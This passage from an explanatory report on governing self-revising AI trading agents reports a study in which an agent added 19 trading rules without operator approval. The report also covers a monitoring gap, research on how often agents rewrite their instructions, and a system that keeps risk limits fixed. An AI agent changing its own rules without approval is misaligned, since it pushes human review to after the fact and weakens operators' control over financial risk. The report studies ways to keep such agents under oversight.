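The agent added 19 rules without approval, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang notes that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, since the operator may have been reorganising a strategy for other reasons. But the removals suggest that human review had shifted to after the rules were added. That may be tolerable for an agent that holds shares for weeks, but the example agent can use up its five-minute cap in ten seconds, so a review eight days later would be much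 too late.

The agent's revisions didn't consistently reduce risk either. When it changed the price at which a stop would sell, it moved the stop closer to the market four times and further away five times.

Its first proposal shows why a firm might still want such an agent. A strategy's rules capped a position at 12, meaning 12% of the portfolio. But the software measured positions as fractions, so the cap was 1,200% and could never have stopped an order. The agent found the mistake and proposed caps that worked, which the operator approved.

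Neither the agent's review nor the code checks caught a more serious problem. For several days, all four live strategies had the status "draft", and the monitoring program covered only active ones. Their stop-losses were off, but every screen showed the strategies as normal. The operator found this by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label. A count of triggered controls would not have revealed the problem, because it would have stayed at zero throughout.

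The study covers one operator, who is also its first author and explained the vetoes partly from memory. No real money was at risk, and someone with savings at stake might review more carefully or interfere more often. The two periods came one after the other, in different markets, with no control group. For these reasons, Zhang doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer.

An EU firm probably couldn't copy the arrangement without human approval. Of the 56 revisions, 49 edited existing trading rules. Changes to decision rules are on ESMA's list, so a designated person would have had to review most of the revisions first.

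### Frozen and adaptive policies

The halved volume is a good reason not to freeze a policy forever, but freezing a policy does let evidence about it accumulate. If an agent rewrites its rules every five trading days and nothing learned about one version carries over to the next, five days without harm rule out only a daily chance of harm above about 45%.

Adapting doesn't reliably improve results either. *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions for gathering information, managing risk and choosing trades. In simulated trading of 15 large US stocks over six separate months, an agent that revised its instructions every five days earned more in four of the months than one with the same tools and fixed instructions. It earned less in April 2025, when the market fell sharply and recovered, and in April 2026, when the market rose almost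 10%.

Average returns were lower when the instructions were revised more often. The table gives average returns over the three months in which Kim and colleagues varied the interval between revisions. The figure for fixed instructions is the average of their results for the same months.

| Instructions revised | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Every day | 0.16% |
| Every 3 days | 0.97% |
| Every 5 days | 1.78% |
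| Every 7 days | 1.54% |
| Never | 1.15% |

An agent that revises its instructions every day probably treats luck as evidence. The differences in profit between revision intervals are small and come from only three runs of each month, so they don't establish five days as the right interval. Profit also doesn't measure harm to the market, and an agent could earn more while doing more harm.

A firm can let its trading strategy adapt while keeping the risk limits fixed. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, a system that follows this principle and ran for five months on a paper-trading account. Steward can propose at most three changes a quarter to the prompts of some of its agents, and a person can undo a whole quarter's changes with one command. Steward cannot propose changes to the code that calculates orders and enforces risk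 limits, or to the prompts of the agents that check risk.

In a backtest from 2015 to 2026, this fixed core reduced the largest fall in portfolio value under all 50 random methods of choosing purchases, typically from 37% to 28%. But with a strategy of buying recent winners, the same core still lost 27% in the semiconductor slump of summer 2026.

Feng and colleagues also replayed recorded inputs to see what each proposed change did. An automatic check had rejected one proposal for being too long, and it made no measurable difference in the replay. Another proposal passed the check and went live. It told an agent to act on opportunities the agent had repeatedly missed, but the agent picked up no more of them than before because nobody had given it a count of past misses. Each replay cost about $16 or $17, so a firm could easily run one before approving a change.

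Limits sometimes have to change too, and a firm can allow this without letting the agent or the desk change them at will. One option is to let software tighten limits but not loosen them. But repeated tightening can make a policy useless. Twenty successive cuts of 5% would take the example's order limit from 2,000 shares to about 720, less than half of what the agent sometimes needs. Tightening can also cause harm directly, since a position limit set below the agent's current holding may force it to sell into a falling market.

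Expiry dates solve part of this problem. If each automatic cut lasts 30 days unless a person renews it, the limit then returns to the approved level and never goes above it. Before a cut expires, the firm should check that the approved level still suits the market, or the limit could loosen while volume is low.

The firm can agree beforehand on emergency powers to loosen a limit quickly. The policy could let a named risk officer widen the price collar from 1% to 3% for one hour during a market-wide fall, but only for orders that reduce the agent's position. With a reference price of $50, selling 200,000 shares could then cost up to $300,000 relative to that price, instead of $100,000. Senior management can decide while markets are calm whether to accept that cost.
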